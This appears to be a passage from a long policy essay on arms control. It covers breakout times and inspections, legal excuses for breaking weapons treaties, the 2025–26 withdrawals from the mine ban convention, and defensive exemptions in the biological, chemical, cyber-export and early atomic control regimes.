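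Some states can also survive responding late to cheating. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, but Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had a similar margin of safety to Britain's. A state with such a margin needs much stronger evidence of cheating before it can call a matching weapon necessary.

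A state can also hedge, which means staying within the ban but keeping the skills, factories or materials to build the weapon quickly if the ban fails. In 1921 British officials noticed that conscription gave France a huge reserve of trained mechanics who could join its air force in an emergency. Hedging is less dangerous than stockpiling because there is no weapon to steal or fire by accident. However, it shortens the hedger's breakout time. If hedging let the state in the example build the weapon in two months instead of six, it would be safer from its rival, but inspectors who took three months to notice the work would be too late to warn the rival. The rival would then have a good reason to hedge as well, and in a crisis both might rush to build the weapon.

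Breakout times can also shrink while everybody obeys the rules. In Gan's example, the leading country starts the pause six months ahead, and a rival that secretly went on working would need twelve months to catch up. Both countries keep adding computer chips during the pause, so after a year the rival would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more. After about 19 months, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the countries gain from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months.

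In Gan's simulation, however, a rival that pulls ahead during a three-year pause still reaches the final level of AI later than the leader, because its research is slower. The shrinking breakout time is therefore dangerous mainly if a country could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

### What inspectors see

Coe and Vaynman explain why a government that isn't cheating may still refuse to let inspectors in. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that each side is complying, but they may also reveal things an attacker would like to know, such as where the guards stand or how little ammunition there is. If no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two sides can't make an agreement that depends on inspections.

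In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections are ruled out only because they reveal more than whether a state is cheating. If they revealed nothing else, some level of inspection would support an agreement however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that nearly perfect inspection is possible and cheap, which is more plausible for missile factories than for a few grams of germs.

Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons work and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction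 as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Obstruction is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and that nine in ten cheating states would obstruct inspectors. If only one in ten honest states would do the same, obstruction should raise the government's estimate to 50 per cent. But if six in ten honest states would also obstruct, the estimate should rise only to about 14 per cent.

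In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly to hide a less sinister secret: its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France found out, it would realise that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth very little.

Careful design can sometimes make it possible to check compliance without exposing secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, when the Americans wanted to inspect any missile site at any time. In the second round of talks, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987. An outside inspector could also report only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust that inspector.

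Better detection technology does not necessarily help. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large AI training runs to each other. Software that is good at spotting an undeclared run in a data centre's records would also be good at using those records to work out how fast a country could mobilise its computers, or where the bottlenecks are. A country may also worry about what future software could extract from the records it shares today. So it shares less, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the country grows more worried about spying.

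Politicians can make this worse. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, neither number came from a technical calculation. Opponents of a ban could treat any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject it. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

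Daley wants monitoring that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what the inspectors have collected. Nobody knows yet whether this could work against a determined government. Inspectors would also have to discover a forbidden training run before someone copied the finished model, or their warning would come too late.

### Governments that turned the inspectors away

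A state has more reason to fear its rival if the two have no agreement, or if there are no inspectors in the rival's laboratories. But sometimes the state itself is responsible for the lack of an agreement or inspectors. The philosopher David Rodin holds that people can't plead a necessity that they culpably created. A doctor who breaks into a pharmacy to get an antidote for a dying patient could say that he had no choice. He couldn't say this if he had poisoned the patient himself, because he could have chosen not to.

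The same principle applies to a government that rejected a workable ban, or signed one and then obstructed the inspectors, and now says it must build the weapon because it can't tell what its rival is doing. It helped create the uncertainty it now cites as a justification, much like the man who destroyed his own Taser and then said he had only a gun.

The refusal has to be culpable, however. Britain and Iraq had real secrets that inspectors might have exposed, and a government isn't at fault merely for rejecting terms that would leave it open to attack. It should at least look for safer terms, as the Americans did with their factory sensor. A government that rejects all terms, or keeps inventing objections because it wants the weapon, doesn't have that excuse.

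The best reply to Rodin's principle is that the patient still needs the antidote. If the doctor stayed outside the pharmacy because he had no right to plead necessity, the patient would die for the doctor's crime. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2012), Larry Alexander argues that a person can be culpable for creating an emergency but not for what he later does about it. According to Christopher's *Exculpation as Inculpation* (2017), most criminal theorists similarly would allow the defence but punish the person for contriving it, whereas the law generally refuses the defence.

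This reply is strong when applied to states, because a government's citizens are in the same position as the patient. Most of them had no say in turning the inspectors away, and their leaders' bad behaviour doesn't take away their claim to protection.

Unlike the doctor, who can't take back the poison, a government can usually still let the inspectors in. If it can, and its rival would accept inspections too, the weapon isn't necessary now, whoever was to blame in the past. The reply helps the government only once that chance has gone, for example because the rival has nearly finished its own weapon. Even then, it justifies no more than the citizens' protection requires. The doctor may break the pharmacy's window, and should pay for it, but he may not take the antidote from another patient who will die without it. Likewise, people in other countries had no part in the refusal, and they don't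 have to accept a greater risk of accidents because of it. The rival may also have started building only because the government turned its inspectors away. If so, it is much less clear that the rival's people are liable to be harmed at all.

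## Do arms treaties leave states a right of self-defence?

A government that wants to build a weapon banned by a treaty it has signed needs a moral case and either a legal excuse for breaking the treaty or a lawful way to leave it. Governments looking for such an excuse or exit usually start with Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. A state using this right must report its actions to the Security Council and may continue until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace.

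Article 51 lets states respond to an armed attack but doesn't mention building weapons beforehand, and Lubin found little on the subject elsewhere in international law. The Charter forbids threats of force, but lawyers have never settled which preparations count as threats. International criminal law covers planning and preparing a war of aggression, but the threshold for prosecution is exceptionally high. The law of armed conflict mostly applies only once fighting has begun. One exception is a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The protocol has 174 parties, but only a handful have publicly acknowledged doing these checks, and the United States, India, Iran and Israel never joined.

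Lubin's survey leaves out arms control treaties, which restrict preparation much more directly. The International Court of Justice (1996) explained in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that a weapon doesn't need a rule permitting it, because states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them. A state that has signed no ban can therefore usually build a weapon without pleading self-defence, so the plea matters only for a state that has signed one.

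### Excuses for breaking a treaty

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when states are responsible for breaking their obligations. Under Article 21, an act is not wrongful if it is a lawful measure of self-defence that conforms to the UN Charter. For example, if a state has promised to keep its ports open to a neighbour's merchant ships and the neighbour invades, Article 21 would excuse the state for closing the ports.

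Self-defence is a weak excuse for a state that secretly builds a banned weapon because it fears a rival will cheat. Nobody has attacked the state yet, so on the wording of Article 51 its right of self-defence has not begun. The excuse also mainly covers obligations owed to the attacker. In its commentary, the Commission left open how self-defence affects a state's obligations to third countries, and a state that breaks a ban with 160 parties breaks its promise to all of them.

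Some treaties also bind a state even when it is under attack. This idea comes from the 1996 opinion, in which the court considered an argument that using nuclear weapons would violate treaties protecting the environment. It asked whether governments had meant those treaties as "obligations of total restraint during military conflict" and decided that they had not. States that joined them therefore kept their right to defend themselves, but they must consider environmental damage when they judge what is necessary and proportionate.

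The Commission turned this into a general test. Self-defence does not excuse a state from an obligation that the parties expressed or intended as a definitive limit even on states at war. Its example is a 1977 convention against modifying the environment as a weapon. The test fits Sreedhar's reading of Hobbes, since a ban on using a weapon would achieve little if it lapsed whenever a party was at war.

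A state could try two other excuses. One is necessity, which in Article 25 is much stricter than the philosophers' condition of the same name. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other parties or of the world as a whole. A state can't use this excuse if it helped to create the danger, a rule that resembles Rodin's view. And if the treaty allows the state to withdraw, building a banned weapon in secret doesn't look like the only way to meet a danger.

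The other excuse is that the rival broke an obligation first, so the state may break one in return as a countermeasure. Countermeasures must not involve force and must be directed only at the state that did wrong. Withholding a payment from a cheating rival could qualify. Building a banned weapon is much harder to direct at one state, because it breaks a promise made to 160 countries.

### What the court could not decide

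The 1996 opinion is best known for leaving open whether self-defence could ever justify using nuclear weapons. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive and universal ban on the threat or use of these weapons. They then split seven to seven on whether such a threat or use could ever be lawful, and the president's casting vote decided the wording. Under that wording, using the weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but the court could not say definitively whether it would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that put a state's survival at stake.

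Of the seven judges who voted against this wording, three had also voted against the finding that there was no universal ban, and the other four had voted for it.

The court was considering a weapon that no treaty had banned outright, so its opinion should not be read as exempting states in mortal danger from every weapons ban. The court said that if a treaty already makes a weapon unlawful, using it for a legitimate purpose such as self-defence does not make it lawful. The judges also considered only the threat and use of the weapon, not its development, and a state developing a weapon in peacetime is rarely in immediate danger of destruction.

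The court also held that threatening to use force is illegal whenever using it would be. This weakens the case for a matching capability. A state that keeps a banned weapon to deter a rival relies on such a threat, so it can't defend the stockpile by saying it hopes never to use it.

### "Never under any circumstances"

Governments can avoid most of these arguments by deciding in advance what will happen if someone attacks. Many attached reservations when they joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Britain, for instance, accepted the ban on using gas and germs in war only towards other states that had joined, and only until an enemy or an enemy's ally broke it. If Germany had attacked Britain with gas, Britain could have responded with gas without violating the protocol, so it would have needed no excuse.

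Nuclear powers also qualified their promises not to use nuclear weapons against Latin American countries that had agreed to do without them. France declared that its promise did not affect its right of self-defence under Article 51, and Britain kept the right to reconsider if one of those countries committed aggression with a nuclear power's support. According to the International Court of Justice, none of the Latin American parties objected.

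Reservations like Britain's made the Geneva Protocol easier to join, but later bans were written to apply in all circumstances. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 allows no reservations, and each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce or stockpile anti-personnel mines. The bans on biological and chemical weapons begin with almost the same words.

An armed attack is a circumstance, so this wording meets the Commission's test about as clearly as any wording could. A party under attack may still defend itself with any lawful weapon it has.

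### Ways out of a treaty

An arms treaty binds a state only while it remains a party, and most arms treaties allow parties to leave. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and describe those events. The biological and chemical weapons conventions have similar clauses, as did the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left by using its withdrawal clause.

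Each government judges for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, so the clause does little to stop a determined state. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. But the notice gives other states time. Suppose a state could build a banned weapon in two months. If it gives three months' notice and starts work only after leaving the treaty, its rivals have five months to respond, compared with two at most if it cheats.

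The second way out applies when another party has cheated. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work, sets out how states may respond to a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A state especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any of the others may suspend its own obligations towards all parties.

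The last rule suits a mutual ban, because one party's secret arsenal can endanger all the others. It also writes into law the idea that a state's promise to disarm depends on its rival keeping the same promise. In February 2019 the United States suspended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, saying that Russia had built a forbidden missile, and it left the treaty six months later. Russia denied the charge, and Article 60 provides no inspector to settle such disputes.

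Under an exception in Article 60, a breach does not allow other parties to suspend provisions that protect human beings in treaties "of a humanitarian character". The enemy's civilians haven't broken any treaty, so they keep their protection even if their government cheats. A state also can't accuse a country of breaching a treaty that country never joined, a difficulty that Russia's neighbours faced.

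### Mines on Russia's border

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Convention in 2025 and early 2026, the first states to do so. All five border Russia and cited the growing Russian threat. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said the danger to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. They also promised to keep protecting civilians in war.

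Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Lithuania's government argued that Russia was using them in Ukraine and that Lithuania might need them to defend itself. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined the treaty.

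Russia never joined either convention, so although the bans were mutual for most members, they did not bind the neighbour that these countries expected to attack them.

But even if Russia had given up its mines, its neighbours might have wanted their own to hold off its larger army. Mines slow down infantry, so a defender would want them even if the attacker had no mines. They therefore pass the test that Jervis's reply to Brodie suggests.

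They also knew that Russia was outside the convention when they joined, so that fact alone could not excuse breaking their word under Hobbes's rule. But Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is plausibly a new and just cause of fear. In any case, these states didn't break their word, because the convention lets any party leave with six months' notice and a full explanation. Pierini (2025) argues that leaving on national security grounds lacks sufficient legal justification, but that seems too strict. Robert Kolb, a Geneva professor of international law, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that the five were free to leave because they were not at war.

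Critics have a better argument when they question whether the mines are necessary. Poland said it was drawing on Ukraine's experience, but Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International says nobody presented data showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* (2026). In the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, say Ukrainians saw Russian mines stall their own offensive. That is evidence that minefields work, but Russia also laid anti-vehicle mines, which the convention allows, so it doesn't show how much the anti-personnel mines added. A government applying the necessity condition would have to compare a minefield that includes anti-personnel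 mines with one that doesn't.

The harm to bystanders is easier to document. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 84 per cent were civilians. Unlike a contagious germ, a mine on Polish soil mostly endangers the people it is there to protect, and Fabre suggests they might reasonably accept that risk. But the mine may still endanger their grandchildren long after the threat from Russia has passed.

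Campaigners cite Lebanon as a counterexample. It joined the convention in May 2026, during a conflict, although Israel has never joined. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) points out that the Lebanese government had for years given the security situation as a reason to stay out. Lebanon shows that a state in danger can choose to do without mines. But it has never produced them and has thousands to clear every year, so its choice is weaker evidence of whether Finland needs them.

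The five states are now rearming at different speeds. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from Polish manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Latvia and Lithuania have also said they intend to develop or acquire such mines. The convention still has 162 parties, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined as the five were leaving.

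### The country that could not leave

Ukraine has a much stronger claim to be acting in self-defence than any of the five, since Russia has invaded it. But Ukraine cannot leave the treaty as easily, because if a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends.

In July 2025 Ukraine therefore announced that it was suspending the convention instead of leaving it. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty* (2025) reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky wanted "at least parity" with Russian forces. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reported the ministry's argument that Russia's mass use of mines had given the aggressor an advantage and put Ukraine in an unjust position that restricted its right of self-defence under Article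 51.

Ukraine had been slow to destroy its mines but had not ignored the ban. Its stockpile fell from about 5.6 million mines in 2015, the year after Russia first attacked it, to 3.4 million in 2020. Zavorotko and Plotnikov say that in 2016 and 2018 Ukraine asked the convention's depositary for a solution for states bound by the convention that are attacked by a state outside it, and got no response. In parliament, 299 of the 334 members present voted for the suspension, and no political party objected.

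Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The article applies only if the old circumstances were an essential basis for the state's consent, the parties didn't foresee the change, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Ukraine cited the invasion and the failure of the Budapest Memorandum, the 1994 agreement in which Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil.

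Critics reply that states that join a treaty on weapons can hardly call war an unforeseen change. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2025) argues that the words "under any circumstances" rule out suspension and that Article 62 doesn't apply during armed conflict anyway. Human Rights Watch (2025) adds that people need disarmament treaties most in wartime.

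Kolb is less certain about Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. He thinks one could argue that Ukraine accepted the ban on the assumption that it would never have to fight a mine-laying invader at a disadvantage. The argument is stronger against the convention's limits on owning mines, which are disarmament rules, than against its ban on using them, which is partly a wartime rule. But no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force. Even with a valid claim, Ukraine could not have suspended the treaty immediately, because it had to follow a procedure that involves the other parties.

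Several parties to the mine ban convention, including Norway, Switzerland and Austria, formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of it. In December 2025 a meeting of the parties concluded that the convention does not allow suspension and that Ukraine must still obey it, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* (2025). No court has ruled on the dispute, and Zavorotko and Plotnikov doubt that any has the power to. Ukraine has continued to make and lay anti-personnel mines, including some that are 3D-printed and some that are dropped by drones.

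The wartime rule makes sense because a government could otherwise promise to give up a weapon, take credit for the promise in peacetime and leave the convention as soon as the weapon became useful. Civilians would then lose the convention's protection when they were most likely to need it.

Zavorotko and Plotnikov answer that Ukraine must choose between two dangers to the same civilians. If it lays mines, some of its own people will step on them. If it doesn't and Russia advances, Russian troops will lay mines in the land they take and keep no records of them. This argument is serious if mines would stop an advance, but much weaker if other defences could stop it.

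The rule also gives a state that expects an invasion a reason to leave the treaty while it is still at peace, because once the fighting starts it can't leave until the war is over. It may leave and then turn out not to need the weapon. Kolb worries that other governments will refuse to join such treaties for the same reason.

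## How have treaties written exemptions for defence?

A state that has signed a weapons ban has few excuses for breaking it, so the ban itself must allow any defensive work the state wants to do. Drafters have to define that work broadly enough for honest governments to protect their people, but narrowly enough that a cheating government can't pass off banned work as defence. The bans on biological and chemical weapons do this in very different ways. The export rules for hacking tools and a 1946 plan to control atomic energy provide two other models.

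### Permission by purpose

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records his decisions on both chemical and biological weapons. The United States would renounce first use of chemical weapons but keep them to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It would give up biological weapons completely, and the Defense Department had to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The biological programme would shrink to defensive research and development, such as immunisation and safety measures.

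A further sentence in the memorandum allowed threat research, the study of those offensive aspects of germs "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required." The memorandum was top secret, and Nixon's public statement the same day mentioned immunisation and safety measures but not this research. A foreign government that believed the statement and then learned that American scientists were studying how to attack with germs would have had good reason for alarm.

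The word "necessary" did little to limit this research, because most research useful for attack is also useful for defence. Someone designing a mask needs to know how small the droplets in a cloud of germs would be, and someone planning an evacuation needs to know how far the cloud would drift and how long the germs would survive in sunlight. A weapons designer needs the same information. A committee of senior officials had to review the programme every year, but the memorandum did not provide for review by anyone outside the government.

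The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which now has 190 parties, based a mutual ban on a similar distinction. Under Article I, no party may develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins unless it can justify the kind and the amount by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Parties also may not have weapons or equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". A government can therefore keep anthrax in a laboratory to test a vaccine, but it can't build a bomb to spread it. The list of forbidden acts begins with development and does not include research.

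The article doesn't name germs or set a limit in grams. *The INTENT Framework*, a paper by Bijl, Cürük and Ding that NTI published in 2025, describes this as a strength. A list drawn up in 1972 would have left out gene editing and germs designed by AI, but a test based on purpose covers them without an amendment.

Exemptions based on purpose are difficult to apply because nobody can see a purpose. A vaccine developer and a weapons designer may both grow dangerous germs, look for ways to keep them alive and make animals inhale them. A visitor could watch both for a week without noticing any difference, because the difference lies in how someone intends to use the results years later, which the scientists themselves may not know.

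Because the article covers the kind and amount of germs, outsiders can at least ask about something physical. A hospital would struggle to justify storing a tonne of anthrax. But a factory making vaccine for a whole country has a legitimate need for large vats of germs, so even a large quantity may prove little.

Governments have also disagreed about what the convention covers. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. At the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said the convention did not apply to insects. In 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council it had found evidence of American-backed biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the charge, and some accused Russia of using the convention to spread disinformation. The convention had no inspectorate that could have settled the matter.

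Negotiators spent the 1990s trying to create a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. The parties have agreed to exchange information every year, including descriptions of their biological defence programmes and their locations. NTI counts only 48 governments that submitted reports for 2016, when the convention had more than 170 parties, and each government chooses what to include. Governments have therefore been largely free to decide what counts as biological defence.

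### Judging a laboratory by how it behaves

Bijl and colleagues want inspectors to stop trying to prove intent and look at conduct. They would score each laboratory from 1 to 4 on four indicators:

- technical risk, such as holding a dangerous germ without a good reason or without proper containment
- executive oversight, including whether the laboratory has a safety committee and trains its staff
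- negligence, such as missing safety plans or a failure to vet employees
- transparency, which suffers if the laboratory hides its methods or refuses audits.

An average of 1 would mean a well-run laboratory with nothing to hide. Tier 4 would mean strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous carelessness, which could justify a formal investigation. Bijl and colleagues think governments would accept these scores more readily than a verdict of guilty or innocent, because a laboratory can score poorly without anyone being accused of making weapons.

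The scheme would catch dangerous work whatever its purpose, which matters because an accidental leak is just as bad for people living near a laboratory as a deliberate one. It is less good at telling defence from attack, because a well-funded weapons programme could have excellent safety committees and neat paperwork, while an underfunded hospital laboratory might have neither. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that combining safety with security can blur the line between accidents and deliberate violations.

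Averaging the scores makes this worse. Suppose a laboratory scores 1 for oversight, negligence and transparency, but 4 for technical risk because it has made a virus more contagious without good reason. Its average is 1.75, which is closest to the tier for research that is probably peaceful but a little careless. Letting a very bad score for technical risk trigger an investigation by itself would be safer.

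The scheme would also need trained auditors and agreed standards, and the convention has neither. One of the most useful suggestions is for a scientific body to advise on how much of a given germ a laboratory can justify storing. This would begin to turn the purpose test into a test of quantity, which is much closer to how the parties to the chemical weapons ban check one another.

### A tonne, and where to keep it

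The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also bases its exemptions on purpose. The text published by NACWC, the Indian authority responsible for the convention, defines protective purposes as those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons". The word "directly" matters because a stockpile of nerve gas wouldn't itself shield anyone, even if a government claimed that it protected its people by frightening the enemy.

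The convention also limits quantities of the chemicals in Schedule 1, a list of the most dangerous ones, such as sarin and mustard gas. These include chemicals that are deadly enough to use as weapons and have little or no permitted use, according to NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may have Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts that it can justify for those purposes. It may never hold more than one tonne in total, or acquire more than one tonne in any year.

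The rules also restrict where a state can make them:

| Place | Permitted purposes | Limit on production | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single small-scale facility | All four | The state's one-tonne total | Declarations and inspections |
| One additional protective facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Declarations and inspections |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Declarations and inspections |
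| Other laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | None |

No reaction vessel at the single small-scale facility may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines can't be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check all this by measuring and examining the equipment, without having to judge anyone's intentions.

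A government must tell the international inspectorate about a new facility at least 180 days before work begins, and supply its exact location, a list of its equipment and detailed diagrams. Every year it reports what the facility made, used and stored, and what it expects to make next year. Inspectors visit the site and monitor it with their own instruments. At the single small-scale facility, they mainly check that the government has declared its production correctly and stayed within the one-tonne limit. At the other declared sites, they also check that the amounts fit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals.

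The rules are stricter for defence than for medicine. A university chemist can make 50 grams of a nerve agent to study how it affects the body without telling the inspectorate, but a chemist who makes the same amount to test a protective glove must do so at a declared site. This makes sense, because other countries would expect a secret weapons programme to start in a military laboratory. But it also gives a dishonest government a reason to describe protective work as research, and inspectors must then guess at its purpose again.

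A tonne is tiny compared with the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that the convention's parties declared and have since destroyed, and it would not last long in a war. But it is far more than a terrorist would need. The cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people with a few litres of impure sarin. The limit therefore protects armies better than it protects civilians, who have to rely on the facility's guards.

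The numerical limits on Schedule 1 chemicals also can't prevent assassinations, for which a few grams are more than enough. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The parties didn't add Novichoks to Schedule 1 until 2019, so the limits didn't apply to them at the time, although the general ban on chemical weapons did. The OPCW (2020), which carries out the inspections, explained that the existing rules on declaring Schedule 1 chemicals would cover the new entries. Until the parties add a newly invented poison to the list, it is subject only to the purpose test.

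Hidden laboratories are another problem. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Even so, the rules make cheating easier to recognise. If inspectors find ten kilograms of sarin in an undeclared warehouse, the government can't justify it by saying it was for testing masks.

### Permission for the people who repair software

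Limits on quantity do not work for software, because anyone with one copy can make a million. Any exemption for AI research will face the same problem. Governments trying to control hacking tools have instead looked at who receives them and for what purpose.

The main agreement covering hacking tools is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of countries coordinate their export controls. Each member agrees to require companies to get a licence before exporting certain goods, but the arrangement is not a treaty and the group can't force members to comply. It doesn't ban anything, so members can go on building hacking tools for themselves.

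During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that Britain and France responded by persuading the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add controls relating to "intrusion software" to its export control list in 2013. The members defined this as software built to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defences, and then either extract data or make a program follow outside instructions. The controls applied to the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and to the know-how for developing it, but not to the software itself.

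This caused trouble for people who defend computers. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a program made in Berlin. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short piece of code that breaks in through it and sends the code to the manufacturer with an explanation. By doing so, she has exported know-how for developing intrusion software. If she has to wait for a licence, the flaw stays open and a criminal may find it too.

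In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls, and it received almost 300 comments. *Information Security Controls* (2021), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, groups the objections under three headings: the controls covered more than anyone had intended, put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and could cripple security research. Companies such as Symantec pointed out that their products work by hooking into a computer and altering how its programs run, much as an intruder would. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on spyware, conceded in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that the controls might catch legitimate security products.

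The United States withdrew its proposal and tried to renegotiate. The other 40 members rejected narrower wording in 2016 but agreed to several changes a year later. The controls on tools now focus on those designed for "command and control" of intrusion software. The controls on know-how no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them) or to cyber incident response (exchanging information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it). Governments can still ask exporters to show that they qualify for these exemptions.

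The researcher in Boston can therefore write to Berlin without a licence. She would not qualify for this exemption if she sent the same know-how to a friend who collects flaws as a hobby. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) gives network administrators, software developers and emergency response teams as examples of people who qualify. Training such people to find and repair flaws can also qualify, but training a foreign group to exploit a flaw in an offensive operation does not.

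American rules also exempt the tools themselves from licensing, with limits that depend on the customer. In one of the bureau's examples, an American security expert plans to train the response team of a partner company in a country subject to extra restrictions. The expert could train the company's own staff without a licence, but the company has also invited some government officials. Because the officials might also receive the controlled tools, the expert needs a licence.

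Exporters also can't use this exemption if they have reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission. This is one of the better tests of defensive purpose. The same program can be used to test a bank's security or to rob the bank, and the bank's consent distinguishes the two uses. Unlike an intention, consent can be written down and shown to an inspector. The test has no equivalent for germs, because the people a germ might infect can't consent in advance.

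The exemption nevertheless has large gaps. The controls cover neither the code that breaks into a computer nor publicly available software. An American company can run its tools on a foreign computer from a server in the United States without exporting anything. Nobody from outside inspects the customer, so the controls depend on how careful the licensing officials are. Human Rights Watch's *European Union* (2026) reports that EU countries have continued to license surveillance technology for governments with long records of using it against journalists and activists. The group obtained data from nearly half of the EU countries that had reported to the European Commission, and found the Commission's published figures too vague to judge whether the rules were working.

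Updating the list is also difficult because every member has to agree. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, Russia has blocked several additions since it invaded Ukraine, so a growing number of countries have adopted those controls separately. Others have turned to voluntary guidelines. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States joined Britain and France in backing guidelines for the spyware industry that human rights groups consider inadequate.

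### An agency that knows how to build the bomb

In 1946 the US government asked five advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group. The advisers began by trying to design a system of inspections and concluded that inspections alone would never be enough.

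Their main reason was that the same plant can make material for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to find out what each country intended to do with it. A single large uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Few talented scientists would want such a dreary job. The inspectors would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting, and would not know to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

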